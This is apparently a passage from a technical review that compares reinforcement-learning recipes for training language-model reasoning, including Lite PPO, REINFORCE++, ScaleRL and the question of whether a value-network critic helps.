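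In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues looked for the fewest additions that would work. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems, sampling eight answers of up to about 8,000 tokens for each prompt. Their best combination for base models, Lite PPO, uses PPO's clipped objective without a critic and adds two techniques: subtracting the group mean from each reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and averaging the loss over all tokens.

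Lite PPO had higher average accuracy on six benchmarks than GRPO and DAPO. DAPO uses a higher clipping limit, treats overlong answers specially, and resamples prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. Liu and colleagues present these results as learning curves, and their configuration file lists a single random seed and 500 steps, so it is hard to tell how large or repeatable the advantage is.

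They also found that some of DAPO's additions help only in certain settings. Raising the upper clipping limit hardly affected the entropy of base models and sometimes hurt their accuracy, but it helped models that had already been post-trained. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model did best with an upper limit of 1.32, and the 8-billion-parameter one with 1.28. Leaving overlong answers out of the loss helped when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but much less when the limit was 20,000. At the longer limit, the excluded answers were more often endless repetitions than unfinished reasoning.

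Liu and colleagues' advice on the standard deviation is harder to apply. On easy problems, training became more stable when they stopped dividing by the batch's standard deviation. If 98 percent of the answers in a batch are right, that standard deviation is 0.14, and a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −7 when the trainer also subtracts the batch mean. But Lite PPO still divides by the batch's standard deviation, which they recommend for easy and hard data alike. They show that this works better than dividing by the group's standard deviation, but it is less clear that it works better than subtracting the group mean alone.

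Hu and colleagues also favor the batch's standard deviation in *REINFORCE++*. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math base model on the MATH problems with each method. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0 percent on AIME 2024 to GRPO's 19.0, and 60.5 percent on AMC 2023 to GRPO's 59.2. GRPO led 73.0 to 72.0 on MATH-500, which resembles the training data. The difference was larger on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO fell behind on puzzles with four or more people.

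These results conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that dividing by the group's standard deviation worked best for a small model on problems of mixed difficulty. Their experiments changed only the divisor, so they are better evidence for that setting. The best divisor probably depends on how much success rates vary across prompts, and the choice matters less than the competing recommendations suggest.

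### Was PPO given a fair chance?

PPO with a value network appears in only two of these comparisons, and it scored lower than GRPO in both. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the gap was 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama. In the tool-use experiment in *REINFORCE++*, PPO averaged 21.85 percent, 0.7 points less than GRPO and about 2 points less than REINFORCE++ with group means.

Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, including PPO. They name batch size, minibatch size and the policy's learning rate as settings they tuned, but don't mention λ or pretraining of the value network, which made the difference between failure and success in *VAPO*. PPO's low scores therefore show that it is harder to set up than GRPO, but not that a well-trained critic is useless. Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic, so it doesn't help settle whether one is useful.

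### Higher ceilings and faster learning

A method can win a short comparison because it learns faster, and still end up worse than its rivals. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two effects by fitting a curve to each run. They model the success rate $R$ on held-out problems after an amount of computation $C$ as

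$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. At four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made 80 percent of its possible gain if $B=1$ and 94 percent if $B=2$.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch, 16 answers per prompt and up to about 14,000 tokens per answer. They started from GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty. They changed one choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then reversed each choice in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

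| Choice | Effect when added to the starting recipe |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling |
| Computing the logits in 32-bit precision | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Leaving groups with equal rewards out of the average | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping prompts once the model solves them 90 percent of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the generator after every update | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
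| Dividing by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither | Little difference |

When Khatri and colleagues started from the full recipe and undid one choice at a time, almost all of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Three runs of ScaleRL suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, and undoing a single choice usually moved it by little more than that. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, reduced $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. The 32-bit logits made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the recipe used CISPO, though they still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

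This pattern suggests that several of the choices solve the same problem. The higher precision reduces the training-inference mismatch, which matters most for a loss that drops tokens based on their ratios. With CISPO, a small error in a ratio slightly changes a token's weight but can't remove the token. A component can therefore look essential in one ablation and redundant in another, depending on the rest of the recipe.

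CISPO's good results here are consistent with its collapse on Countdown, since the two experiments differed in setup. ScaleRL's trainer was never more than eight updates ahead of the generator, and the generator received new weights after every update. In the Countdown experiment, the trainer made 16 updates on answers from a single old policy. Khatri and colleagues also found CISPO less sensitive than DAPO to its clipping setting, so it needs less tuning.

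The setting that does better early in training can do worse in a longer run. Models trained with small batches learned faster at first but reached a lower ceiling than those trained with large batches. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Experiments like Carrino and colleagues', which used 1,800 easy problems and very short answers, cannot detect such effects. Varying the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, hardly changed the fitted curves.

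The ceilings are extrapolations, though, so they are uncertain. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts from this kind of curve are reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training. Before that, a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling, fits about equally well. The ceilings from the 4,000-hour runs are especially uncertain, because the fits left out the first 1,500 hours.

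ScaleRL also leaves the question about PPO open, since none of the recipes in the study had a value network.

### What the published recipes keep

None of the recipes that came out of these studies has a critic. Reinforce-Rej filters prompts and uses no baseline, while the six recipes in the table all subtract the mean reward of the group. They differ in the rest:

| Recipe | Limit on the ratio | KL penalty | Advantage divided by | Correction for old data |
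|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG (2025) | None | No | Nothing | None |
| Lite PPO (2025) | PPO's clipping | No | Batch standard deviation | Token ratios |
| REINFORCE++ with group means (2025) | PPO's clipping | Yes | Batch standard deviation | Token ratios |
| ScaleRL (2025) | Cap on the weight | No | Batch standard deviation | Capped token ratios |
| RGRA (2026) | None | Yes | Group standard deviation | None |
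| Adaptive clipping (2026) | Separate limits for five groups of tokens | No | Group standard deviation | Token ratios |

The recipes without any limit come from the experiments that depended least on one. ScaleRL is the only recipe here built for heavily asynchronous training. It measures its ratios against the probabilities from the generation software, so the ratios correct for both the training-inference mismatch and old weights. Large runs also commonly drop the KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's Magistral as precedents.

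Two training reports from 2026 describe a return to using a critic. Hou and colleagues used one in the method that helped train GLM-5.2, and Prignano and colleagues used one in Violetto's last reinforcement learning run. Both groups pretrained the critic and updated it more often than the policy. The studies whose ablations found PPO inferior do not report doing this.
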